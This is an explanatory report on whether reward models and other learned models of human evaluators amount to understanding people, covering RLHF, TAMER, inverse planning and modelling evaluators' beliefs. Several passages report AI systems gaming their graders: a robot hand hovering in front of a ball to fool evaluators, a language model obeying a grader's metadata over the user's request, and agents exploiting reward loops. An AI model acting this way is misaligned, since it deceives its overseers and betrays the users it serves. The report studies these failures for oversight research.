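# Whether learned models of human evaluators amount to understanding of other minds

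## What does it mean for a machine to model its evaluators?

Many artificial agents learn from people who judge what they do. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one, or reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the one she prefers, and training shifts the agent's behaviour towards those choices. People cannot judge everything an agent does, so engineers usually train it on predictions of what the judges would approve. An evaluator is a person whose judgements train or test the agent, and an evaluator model is any learned structure that predicts what evaluators would approve. People readily say that the resulting system "knows what we like" or "understands what users want". Whether that is true depends partly on how the system is engineered and partly on what such words mean.

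### Reward, policy and feedback

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and leave it alone when it is warm, because doing so brings more reward. The only person involved in this example is whoever chose the target temperature.

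An agent's policy is the part of it that chooses its actions. Formally, a policy is a function that gives the probability of each available action in each state of the agent's surroundings. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

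Somebody can write down a thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for most of what people want from a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, but it is unclear what function. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. In other cases there is no correct answer to approximate. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The question of which poem is better has no correct answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States, but most readers will prefer one, and a machine can learn from that preference.

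Having a person reward the agent at every step would take far too much human time, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a second network to provide the rewards. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The second network learns to fit the choices collected so far, and the agent's policy trains only on the rewards that network produces. All of this happens at the same time. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and they gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

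This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became the standard way of turning a raw language model into a chatbot. Here the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the response gets a single score. The early recipe, as Lambert describes it, had three steps: training on about ten thousand examples to teach the question-and-answer format, training the second network on comparisons of responses to about a hundred thousand prompts, and reinforcement learning against that network, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training began with. Recipes have since grown to many rounds and now include tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This report therefore uses "grader" for whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a learned network or a program, and "evaluator" only for people.

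### Where an evaluator model can sit

The most obvious place to look for a model of the evaluators is the second network, which engineers call a reward model. It is separate from the agent, takes in a piece of behaviour and returns only a number. The higher the number, the more likely it is that a person would prefer that behaviour. This provides a cheap training signal when the evaluator is absent. Lambert observes that a reward model at best reduces preferences with many dimensions to one scale, and that the usual set-up ignores how people's preferences shift while they work through a long series of examples.

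A designer can instead have the agent reason explicitly about what a person wants. The main framework for this is the assistance game, earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to an assistant for the building game Minecraft. When a player marks out the foundation of a house, the assistant digs it. If the assistant builds the walls too tall and the player breaks one of the excess blocks, it infers the correct height and breaks the rest. Such an assistant needs a model of the human that gives the probability of each action she might take, given her goal. It can then work backwards from what she did to what she probably wants.

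In the formal model in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the machine revises its belief about the human's goal after each human action, and the size and direction of the revision depend on the person's whole policy as well as the action. For example, breaking a block is stronger evidence that the block was misplaced if the player corrects every slip than if the player likes to knock things down. This approach is meant to help someone whose goal the machine does not yet know, and to give the machine a reason to learn that goal. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF gives no such reason, because it rewards single responses that raters like, and raters can be fooled. RLHF is still related to this approach, since Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

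A machine might infer both an evaluator's aims and what she believes she is looking at. In an early experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. A robot trained on this approval at face value learns to put its hand in front of balls. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what the evaluator believed had happened and treating her approval as approval of that. If she approved because she thought she saw a grasp, the machine should infer that she values grasping. Their proposal is theoretical and requires far more knowledge of the evaluator than any reward model does.

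A policy trained for long enough against a grader may also come to represent the grader and use that representation, even though no designer built it in. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will earn a good score. In one example, a user asked a language model partway through training for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt happened to show a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model followed the grader instead of the user.

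A representation of its grader helps a policy score higher. It mostly worries developers, because a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims at what they intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The graders in this work are automated, so even a policy that clearly models its grader may not be modeling a person.

A high score does not show that a machine represents its evaluators. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It did well in training without tracking the coin or the people who wanted it collected.

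### Four terms

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether a chimpanzee had this capacity, according to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of somebody who opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it again. We infer that he is hungry and was looking for food. They add that the capacity includes recognising that another person's mental states may differ from one's own, which is why psychologists often test it with stories about people who hold false beliefs. Behaviour-reading, by contrast, is prediction from observable cues alone. For example, an observer could learn that people who open the fridge at seven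 have usually eaten by half past, and predict this accurately without attributing hunger to them.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean a state's property of being about something. The term has no special connection to acting on purpose. A belief that the examiner is strict, for example, is about the examiner. A bruise carries some information about the door that caused it, but it is not about the door.

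Understanding is harder to define. *Machine understanding*, an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, treats it as a relation between a system and a target, and leaves open what the relation is. On some accounts, the system must have the right kind of internal model of the target; on others, understanding depends on what the system can do. Here the target is an evaluator, with her aims, beliefs and reasons for judging as she does. Applying theory of mind to an evaluator may amount to understanding her, but it is better to begin by keeping the two terms separate, because one can attribute a belief to somebody wrongly, or correctly without knowing why she holds it.

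Social responsiveness means responding to someone as a person with reasons and a point of view, not only as a source of reward. It is a way of treating people, which is different from understanding them.

### The pupil and the examiner

A pupil is preparing for a history exam that Mr Hale has marked for years. She reads old scripts and notices that essays with a counter-argument just before the conclusion get high marks. She starts putting one in every essay, and she can predict her marks to within a point or two. She may have done all this without thinking about Mr Hale. Her rule is about essays, and she would have learned the same rule if a machine had given the same marks.

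Suppose the student now thinks about Mr Hale, and comes to believe that he likes counter-arguments because they make an essay longer. In fact he detests padding. Her belief is still about him even though it is false, but she does not understand what he is doing when he marks. As long as her counter-arguments happen to be good, her marks will not show this misunderstanding.

Suppose instead that she gets Mr Hale right. He thinks that nobody has earned a conclusion without facing the best case against it. He also wrongly believes that a certain treaty came before a certain war. She can now predict how he would mark a sham counter-argument or an essay on a topic he has never set, and that he will strike out a correct date. In the ordinary sense of the word, she understands him, at least in this part of his life. But she may still treat him only as an obstacle to good marks, writing the wrong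 date because he will tick it and never thinking to tell him that he is mistaken.

A student can treat her teacher as somebody with a point of view that she might have to answer, and still be very bad at guessing what he thinks. For example, a different girl, new to the school, might read his comments in the margin as reasons, write back that he has misread her second paragraph, and be ashamed to hand in a date she knew was wrong.

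The pupil's case is an imperfect guide to machines because nobody doubts that she can think about people. If her rule turns out to be about essays, we conclude only that she did not bother to think about Mr Hale. We cannot assume that a reward model has this general ability, and whether any of its states are about a person at all is part of the dispute.

### The question

The question "Does the AI understand its evaluators?" is too loose to answer. The framework of *Machine understanding* shows that it specifies neither which system is meant nor what that system would have to understand. The reward model predicts verdicts and never acts, while the policy acts and may contain no model of any evaluator. It is easy to credit "the AI" with both the reward model's predictions and the policy's conduct, although neither component has both. Predicting which of two answers a person will pick is also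 different from grasping what she believed about them and why she cared. And when the training data pool many people's choices, there may be no single evaluator to understand.

If a system predicts an evaluator's verdicts well, what further facts about it would justify saying that it also understands the evaluator?

Several kinds of fact could bear on whether a system understands its evaluator. One is what the system predicts in unfamiliar cases, especially when the evaluator is mistaken about what she sees. Another is its internal organisation, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as evidence. The paper distinguishes, for instance, a model that has linked the many appearances of one thing into a single concept from one that also tracks changing facts about it. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi use cases from the philosophy of science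 to ask whether even an internal model that tracks things and predicts what follows from them captures human-level understanding. It could also matter how a state inside the system came to be connected with the evaluator, a question that theories of intentionality address. What the system does with its predictions bears more directly on social responsiveness, though some would say it bears on understanding too.

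Somebody might reply that the list should be empty, because a system that correctly predicted the evaluator's verdicts in every possible case would already understand her. Somebody else might hold that even all the items on the list together would not be enough for a machine. Both replies are easier to assess for a particular system, and the simplest one to start with is the reward model, which is trained only to match people's choices.

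## What does a reward model learn about the people who judge?

Before reward models became standard, several researchers had a person give the rewards, which the learning algorithm treated like any other signal from its environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal examined whether people give rewards in the way such an algorithm assumes. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could not tell it what to do, but they could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 and could attach that reward to an object, such as the bowl. The algorithm ignored the attachment and applied every reward to the state of the whole kitchen.

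People used the rewards for more than judging what the robot had done. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still sitting on the shelf. This could not have been praise for the robot's actions, so the researchers concluded that these people were telling it what to pick up next. About 70 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. People may also have stopped giving negative rewards because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them.

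The trainers also revised their view of the robot during training. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that it made no difference, and people gave more rewards over time, apparently because they had realised that their feedback was working. All but one succeeded in teaching the task. But Sophie's algorithm had no representation of the trainers, and it received the same number whether they meant "well done", "pick that up" or "keep going".

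### Predicting the trainer

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) describe an agent that learns a model of its trainer's rewards. At each step, the agent compares any reward or punishment the trainer has given since the last step with the one it predicted, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It then takes the action the model predicts she will reward most. Once the model is accurate, the agent can continue without her, choosing the actions she would have rewarded. It does not plan for later rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she judges it.

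In Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best comparable method that learned without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

A TAMER agent has an evaluator model in the sense of this report. It also relies on some facts about the trainer as a person, but Knox and Stone put those in by hand. The agent learns nothing from the trainer's silence, because she may not be paying attention or may have left. When she presses a key, the agent divides the credit among recent actions, because people take time to react and it isn't certain which action she meant. In a task where a simulated car acted every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that her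 reaction time was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If she presses the key just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three-eighths each.

They also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a learning rule that could adapt as the trainers' feedback changed. If a trainer starts punishing a move she used to reward, the predicted reward for that move falls in the same way whether she has become stricter or changed her mind about the game.

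### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to deep networks in 2017. They asked people to compare clips rather than to score them, because they found that people compare much more consistently than they score. Their reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, based on what the agent observed and what it did, and the clip's score is the sum of these numbers. If two clips have the scores rA and rB, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is

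P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two clips have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose clip A scores 1.2 and clip B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a probability of 0.73 that the person will choose A. Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to her actual choice. If she chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If she chooses B, which had a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to raise the score of the clip she chose and lower the score of the other. The size of the push is the probability the model assigned to the clip she didn't choose, so in this example choosing B pushes the scores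 nearly three times as hard as choosing A. If she calls the clips equally good, training counts half a choice for each.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so we can't tell from a single score whether the person liked a clip or thought both clips were dreadful. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescale the scores before using them.

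The policy then trains on these scores and, unlike a TAMER agent, takes later rewards into account. Its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare. The program chooses which pairs to show by training several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and looking for pairs on which their predictions differ most. This disagreement measures the models' uncertainty, which may not match how unsure the person would be.

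Fresh comparisons matter because the policy soon behaves in ways the early clips did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The policy was pursuing the part of the goal that the reward model had captured.

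Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned the backflip from 900 comparisons and about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. DeepMind (2017) said the system could learn the backflip from a non-expert, but according to the paper, the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

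The network learned to score backflips highly, so in a sense it learned what these people wanted. For most of the other robot tasks, though, the judges were contractors following written instructions. In Hopper's ordinary task, for example, they were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tie-breaker. A contractor could follow these instructions perfectly while thinking that hopping to the right was pointless. The scores would then fit her choices very well but contain nothing about her own view of hopping.

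The formula assumes that the person's choices become less predictable as the scores get closer. Christiano and colleagues also assume that she answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the prediction in the worked example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. The researchers chose this error rate instead of having the network learn it from her answers, and it is the same for every judge and every pair of clips.

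### The hand in front of the ball

Limits on what the judge can see are a harder problem. In an OpenAI post by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, a robot hand only seemed to grasp a ball. It had moved between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on the evaluators' flat screen. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

The reward model had succeeded at its own task, because people approved of those clips and it predicted their approval. The researchers, not the model, worked out that the evaluators had been fooled, so they changed what the evaluators saw.

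Suppose an evaluator compares a real grasp, filmed from a bad angle, with a hand hovering in front of the ball, and chooses the hovering hand. She may have seen the real grasp and disliked it because it was clumsy, or she may not have seen that it was a grasp at all. Either way, her choice enters the data in the same form, so it produces the same loss and the same change in scores, and the real grasp ends up with a lower score than the hovering hand. Collecting more choices under the same conditions would only make the model more confident of this difference.

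If the white lines helped her see better, they should change her choice under the explanation that she had not seen the grasp, but not under the explanation that she disliked it. A reward model of this kind cannot represent that difference. In the paper's robot tasks, its input consists of quantities such as positions and velocities, while the person watches a video. If the researchers built the grasping system the same way, the white lines did not change the reward model's input, so it would have given every clip the same score as before until new judgements corrected it.

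A larger network that received the video itself could learn that people approve of hovering hands when there are no white lines and disapprove when there are, which would improve its predictions. But it would still be treating the lines as a feature of the clip that affects approval, and its better predictions wouldn't show that it represented what the evaluator believed.

Christiano and colleagues knew that judges cannot see everything. The original reward functions for the robot tasks penalised large torques, or turning forces, but the researchers removed this penalty because a person cannot see a torque. They also let contractors answer "can't tell" when they could not follow or evaluate a clip. This is the only answer in which judges report on their own state of knowledge, and the program leaves those comparisons out of the data.

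Even this information was partly lost in a task where the robot had to balance a pendulum. The instructions told contractors that a visible pendulum that had not fallen was better than one they could not see. No model could infer from the contractors' choices whether a clip lost because the pendulum had fallen or because it had gone off the screen.

One remedy is to let people say more. In an interview for The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, suggested that people could give feedback in language, or point to the parts of the screen that showed good behaviour. An evaluator could then write "I couldn't see whether it was holding the ball", which a choice between two clips can't convey. Another remedy is to model the evaluator's beliefs explicitly, as Lang and Forré propose.

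### Many judges, one score

Engineers usually pool the choices of many people and fit one reward model to all of them. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges always prefer the shorter of two answers and the other 40 always prefer the longer. If everybody judges the same number of pairs, a well-fitted model will score the shorter answer about 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 0.6 probability that it wins. No judge has this mild preference for brevity, since each has a firm preference one way or the other. The model would make the same prediction if all 100 judges were torn and each chose the shorter answer six times in ten.

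A reward model can also fail to describe the group. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds for every pair, although each person has a clear ranking and every pair has a majority favorite.

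Lambert connects such cases to the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, which show that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. He also points out that reinforcement learning was developed around stable, well-defined rewards, which is hard to reconcile with reducing many people's desires to a single function. Early experiments gave some sign of this difficulty. On most Atari games, human feedback did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of artificial judgements that always matched the game's score. Christiano and colleagues mention contractors' mistakes and disagreements with one another as possible reasons for the weaker results.

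Pooling matters for the question of understanding because it is unclear whose mind a pooled score would be about. An engineer could give each judge her own model, or add an input that identifies her. Either change would account for the 60 and the 40, but it would not explain why any judge prefers short answers or help with the evaluator who failed to see the grasp.

### Reward models that write

The reward models for Hopper were small networks with two layers of 64 units. Reward models for chatbots are usually language models with the last step changed. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. The network takes the prompt and the response as input and produces a long list of numbers at the final position, which one further layer reduces to a single score. Engineers train it with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used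 for clips.

As of 2026, many reward models are generative reward models, which produce a critique or a list of criteria before choosing the better response. We might hope that the critique gives the human judges' reasons, which a score alone leaves out.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, give grounds to doubt that a reward model that predicts people's verdicts has learned the reasons for them. Their model writes its own criteria for comparing two responses, judges which response does better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. When they trained it by rewarding only correct overall verdicts, its accuracy on those verdicts rose from 72.75 to 74.93 per cent. Its accuracy on the separate criteria fell from 58.62 to 54.28 per cent, measured against reference evaluations that another language model had drawn up from people's written feedback.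 Chen and colleagues explain that a model can pick the winner from something superficial, such as length or style, and then write judgements that support its choice.

The researchers used a separate model to judge one criterion at a time, without seeing the overall verdict, and rewarded their main model for agreeing with it. This raised accuracy to 63.37 per cent on the criteria and 76.15 per cent on the verdict. When they also used reference lists of criteria to guide the training, the figures rose to 65.75 and 76.68 per cent. The written evaluation can therefore be made more reliable, but it is mostly about the responses, for example whether one is more accurate, rather than the people judging them. The main model also first learned to write evaluations from examples produced by a language model, which annotated pairs of responses already labelled with the preferred one. These annotations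 give plausible reasons for the preference, but where a person made the original choice, they may not be that person's reasons.

Researchers often look inside a reward model by probing it, which means freezing the network and training a small classifier to predict some property from its internal activations. If the classifier succeeds on new cases, the network carries information about that property. Huo and colleagues probed reward models for the harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of responses. In a reward model built on Llama 3.1, the probe recovered harmlessness 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80.4 per cent in the baseline, a chat version of Llama 3.1. The gain for correctness was much smaller, from 69.4 to 72.6 per cent.

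Reward training does not always help. In a reward model built on the language model Mistral, the probe did slightly worse on harmlessness than in the baseline, though much better on correctness. Some of the high scores are also suspect. The probe scored exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity in five reward models, probably because it gave the more common label every time. All six properties describe the response. The researchers did not test for information about what the judge had noticed, what she believed or which judge she was, so the results do not show that such information is absent.

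A model that outputs a single score may also represent more than one thing internally. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) examines models that check whether a mathematical statement has been translated correctly into formal language. For two of these models, the paper compares the output score with a probe of the internal features, measuring how often each ranks a randomly chosen case of the target kind higher than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. Guessing would give 0.5. The output scores reached about 0.76, while the probes reached 0.90 and 0.88, so the networks contained information that their scores did not fully use. These models judge mathematics, so the result is not direct evidence about models of people, but a chatbot's reward model could likewise contain more information than its score reveals.

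### What the model has no variable for

The standard reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. It can learn which features of a response go with approval, and how strongly, averaged over the people who supplied the choices. To predict approval of a medical answer, for example, it may need to detect accuracy, tone and whether the answer addresses the question.

A reward model has no separate variables for the person judging, what she could see, what she believed about it or why she cared. Designers can fill some of these gaps with fixed assumptions, such as TAMER's reaction times and the 10 per cent error rate, but those assumptions come from the designers' own thinking about the judge.

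For Hopper's small network, this nearly settles the question, since its only inputs were the robot's observations and actions. The answer is less clear for a reward model made from a language model, which starts with what the language model has already learned from text about people and their mistakes. Training on choices could put some of that to use. If judges often approve of confident answers that contain an error they are unlikely to notice, a network might predict this by representing what such people tend to know. It might equally learn that confident answers score well. The loss does not favour the first solution over the second when both predict the same choices, so an engineer who wants the model to track what the evaluator believed cannot rely on standard training for this.

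## Can a machine infer what an evaluator wants and believes?

An engineer can explicitly include the evaluator's beliefs and desires in the model as variables, which the machine then estimates from what she does. A well-known way to do this is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In planning, a person chooses an action based on their beliefs and desires. For example, somebody who wants tea and thinks it is in the left-hand cupboard opens that cupboard. Inverse planning assumes that people choose more or less reasonably, and infers from an action the beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable.

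### From an act to a mind

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | act) ∝ P(act | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the probability, before the person acted, that she had a particular combination of belief and desire. The term before it is the probability that someone with that combination would act as she did. Multiplying the two for every combination, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each combination given her action.

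Suppose a guest is in a kitchen with tea in the left cupboard and coffee in the right. An observer thinks she is equally likely to want either drink. He also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she knows which cupboard is which, and a 20 per cent chance that she has them the wrong way round. He assumes that nine times out of ten she will open the cupboard where she thinks her drink is. She opens the left cupboard, looks at the tea, closes the door and opens the right one.

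| She wants | She first thought the tea was | Before she acts | After she opens the left | After she then opens the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | on the left | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| coffee | on the left | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| tea | on the right | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| coffee | on the right | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

After the first act, the observer thinks she probably wants tea, and he still puts the chance that she has the cupboards mixed up at 0.20. After the second act, he thinks she probably wants coffee (0.76) and was probably mistaken at the start (0.53).

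The same reasoning applies to an evaluator if we treat her approval as an act. She presses the button because she wants a grasp and thinks she has seen one. But people often reward a learner to change what it does next, so a machine also has to infer something about the purpose of her rewards.

### Incentive or message

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, ask whether people learn from criticism the same way they learn from the prick of a thorn. Their theoretical argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Reward is a feature of an experience, such as the taste of honey. Value is a prediction of the rewards an action will lead to, so opening a honey jar has value before any honey is tasted. A learner can treat praise as a reward to collect, or as a message that its last action has value.

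Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get the praise, she has no reason to continue once he leaves the room. If she takes the praise as information, she may keep sharing because she thinks it leads to something she would like, such as friends. She may also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, in which case she has adopted one of her father's rewards as well as his view of how to get them.

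A learner that only maximises reward can go wrong even while the teacher is present. Suppose a trainer gives a virtual dog 1 point for each step towards a goal, 5 points for arriving and nothing for stepping back. When the dog is one step short of the goal, it can finish for 5 points or step back and forth forever, earning 1 point on every second step. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the pacing is worth 0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + …, or about 9.7 points, so the dog never arrives. With γ = 0.5, the pacing is worth only about 0.67 points, so the dog walks to the goal. The trainer could stop the pacing by punishing every backward step, but in a larger task she would have to anticipate every such loop.

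Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil ran an experiment in 2015, summarised by Ho and colleagues, in which people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal while avoiding certain areas. Nearly everyone rewarded the dog for walking along the path as well as for reaching the goal. Some dogs ran a standard reward-maximising algorithm and turned back to earlier parts of the path to earn more rewards. People kept rewarding the steps the dogs were exploiting.

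The researchers conclude that people were commenting on the value of each step rather than setting up incentives. This fits the results, but some trainers may have intended their rewards as incentives and designed them badly, since it is hard to design incentives without loops.

People tend to stop giving feedback once a learner has got the task right. A learner that treats feedback as a reward to maximise then gradually unlearns the correct behaviour, because it is no longer rewarded. One that treats feedback as a message from the evaluator has no reason to do this, since a lack of feedback isn't evidence that the action has become worse.

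Children often keep doing what they were rewarded for after the rewards stop. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, children rewarded for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards ended. But stickers had this effect as well as praise, so the result doesn't show that the children were interpreting a message. Ho and colleagues call the evidence for such interpretation circumstantial, since most of it comes from research on imitation and demonstration.

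Knox and Stone's TAMER agent learns from people's rewards without a theory of mind. It avoids both problems because it neither plans for later rewards nor learns anything from silence. The failures of maximisers are therefore a reason not to treat feedback as a total to maximise, but they don't show that a machine needs a theory of mind to learn from it.

The case for inferring what the teacher has in mind is stronger when one piece of feedback has to cover many actions. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the counter, where there is a shiny object that she knows is a knife. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he may work out that she would also object to his climbing onto the counter or playing with the object. A learner that merely associated the scolding with nearby things might come to avoid the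 refrigerator. Ho and colleagues concede that a designer could give an ordinary learner a map of its surroundings that produced the right generalisation, so they argue that the mother's goals explain that generalisation more simply. Some algorithms already do something similar. One that Loftin and colleagues published in 2014 uses rewards and punishments as evidence about which task the trainer is trying to teach.

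### What the evaluator could see

An evaluator can intend her approval as an honest message and still be wrong about what she is approving. The robot hand, for example, seemed to be holding a ball when it was only in front of it. Suppose 30 per cent of clips show a real grasp, and the evaluator approves 90 per cent of those. She approves only 10 per cent of the clips without a grasp when she has a clear view, but 80 per cent when the hand blocks her view of the ball.

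Out of 100 clips, 30 show a real grasp, and she approves 27 of them. Of the other 70, she approves 7 if her view is clear and 56 if it is blocked. After she approves, the chance that the grasp was real is

- with a clear view, 27/(27 + 7) = 0.79
- with a blocked view, 27/(27 + 56) = 0.33

When the evaluator's view is blocked, her approval provides almost no information, because it raises the chance only from 0.30 to 0.33. Her disapproval would be more informative, lowering the chance to 0.18. A machine that wrongly assumed her view was clear would put the chance at 0.79 after she approved.

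More evaluators may not help much. If ten people with blocked views all approved, and their errors were independent, the chance of a real grasp would rise to 0.58. But people watching the same video are likely to be fooled by the same camera angle. If they are, their errors aren't independent, and later approvals add very little to the first.

This calculation takes it for granted that the evaluator wants a real grasp. Lang and Forré address the reverse problem, in which the machine knows what the hand did and has to find out what she wants. They suppose that she cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each feature a weight, which is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. The true worth of a behaviour to her, and the feedback she gives on it, are then

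worth = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

feedback = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …

where the w's are her weights, the a's are the amounts of each feature actually present, and the b's are the amounts she believes are present. The machine knows the a's and b's. It uses her feedback to solve for the weights, and then judges behaviour by the a's.

In one of their examples, a person evaluates computer code and fails to notice a security vulnerability. Suppose she gives the code a score of 2 because it is valid, and validity is the only feature she thinks it has. The machine can infer that validity is worth 2 to her, but it can't infer how much she values or dislikes vulnerabilities. A weight of +5 on vulnerabilities fits her feedback as well as −5 does, and a system that used +5 would write insecure code.

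Even with an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, Lang and Forré's method leaves some ambiguity. This ambiguity consists of every change to her weights that would not affect any feedback she has given but would change the value of something the system might do.

More evidence can remove the ambiguity, even if the evaluator keeps making the same mistake. Suppose she also sees valid code with a vulnerability that she does notice, and gives it −3. Vulnerabilities must then have a weight of −5. The machine can go back to the first piece of code and change its score from 2 to −3, although she still sees nothing wrong with it.

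Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the features of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature combinations the evaluator has at some time believed she saw. She can therefore often be wrong, as long as she sometimes notices each kind of fault. Prior knowledge can replace some of the evidence. In another of their examples, a machine needs a child's verdicts on four suitable stories to learn how much she likes each of four features. Three are enough if the machine already knows that her weight for scariness is the exact opposite of her weight for moral lessons.

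The difficulty is obtaining the evaluator's beliefs. In the main theory, somebody else has already supplied them, and the machine uses them to infer what she wants. Lang and Forré suggest some ways to obtain these beliefs in practice, but regard this as the most speculative part of their proposal.

If the evaluator's view is only missing some information, the engineer could train the reward model on just what the evaluator saw and then apply it to the full record. For the robot hand, the reward model would learn to reward grasping from the flat picture, in which there seems to be a grasp. Applied to the full record, which shows no grasp, it would give no reward. Apart from the reward model's input during training, this is ordinary RLHF. It could correct for the evaluator's mistake without any variable for her beliefs, because the model would be trained on the same view she judged.

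This doesn't work for an evaluator who sees all the code but doesn't understand it. Here they suggest prompting a capable language model to consider the code as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to notice what people miss. They acknowledge that a model may imitate a person in its output without doing so in its internal representations. There is also no particular reason to expect an earlier version of the model to miss the same things as a human evaluator.

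### Learning the model from behaviour

In inverse planning, designers specify what people might want, what they might believe and how the two lead to action. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to have a network learn all this from observed behaviour. The network, ToMnet, observes many artificial agents and learns to predict what a new one will do. One part summarises the agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarises its behaviour so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next moves.

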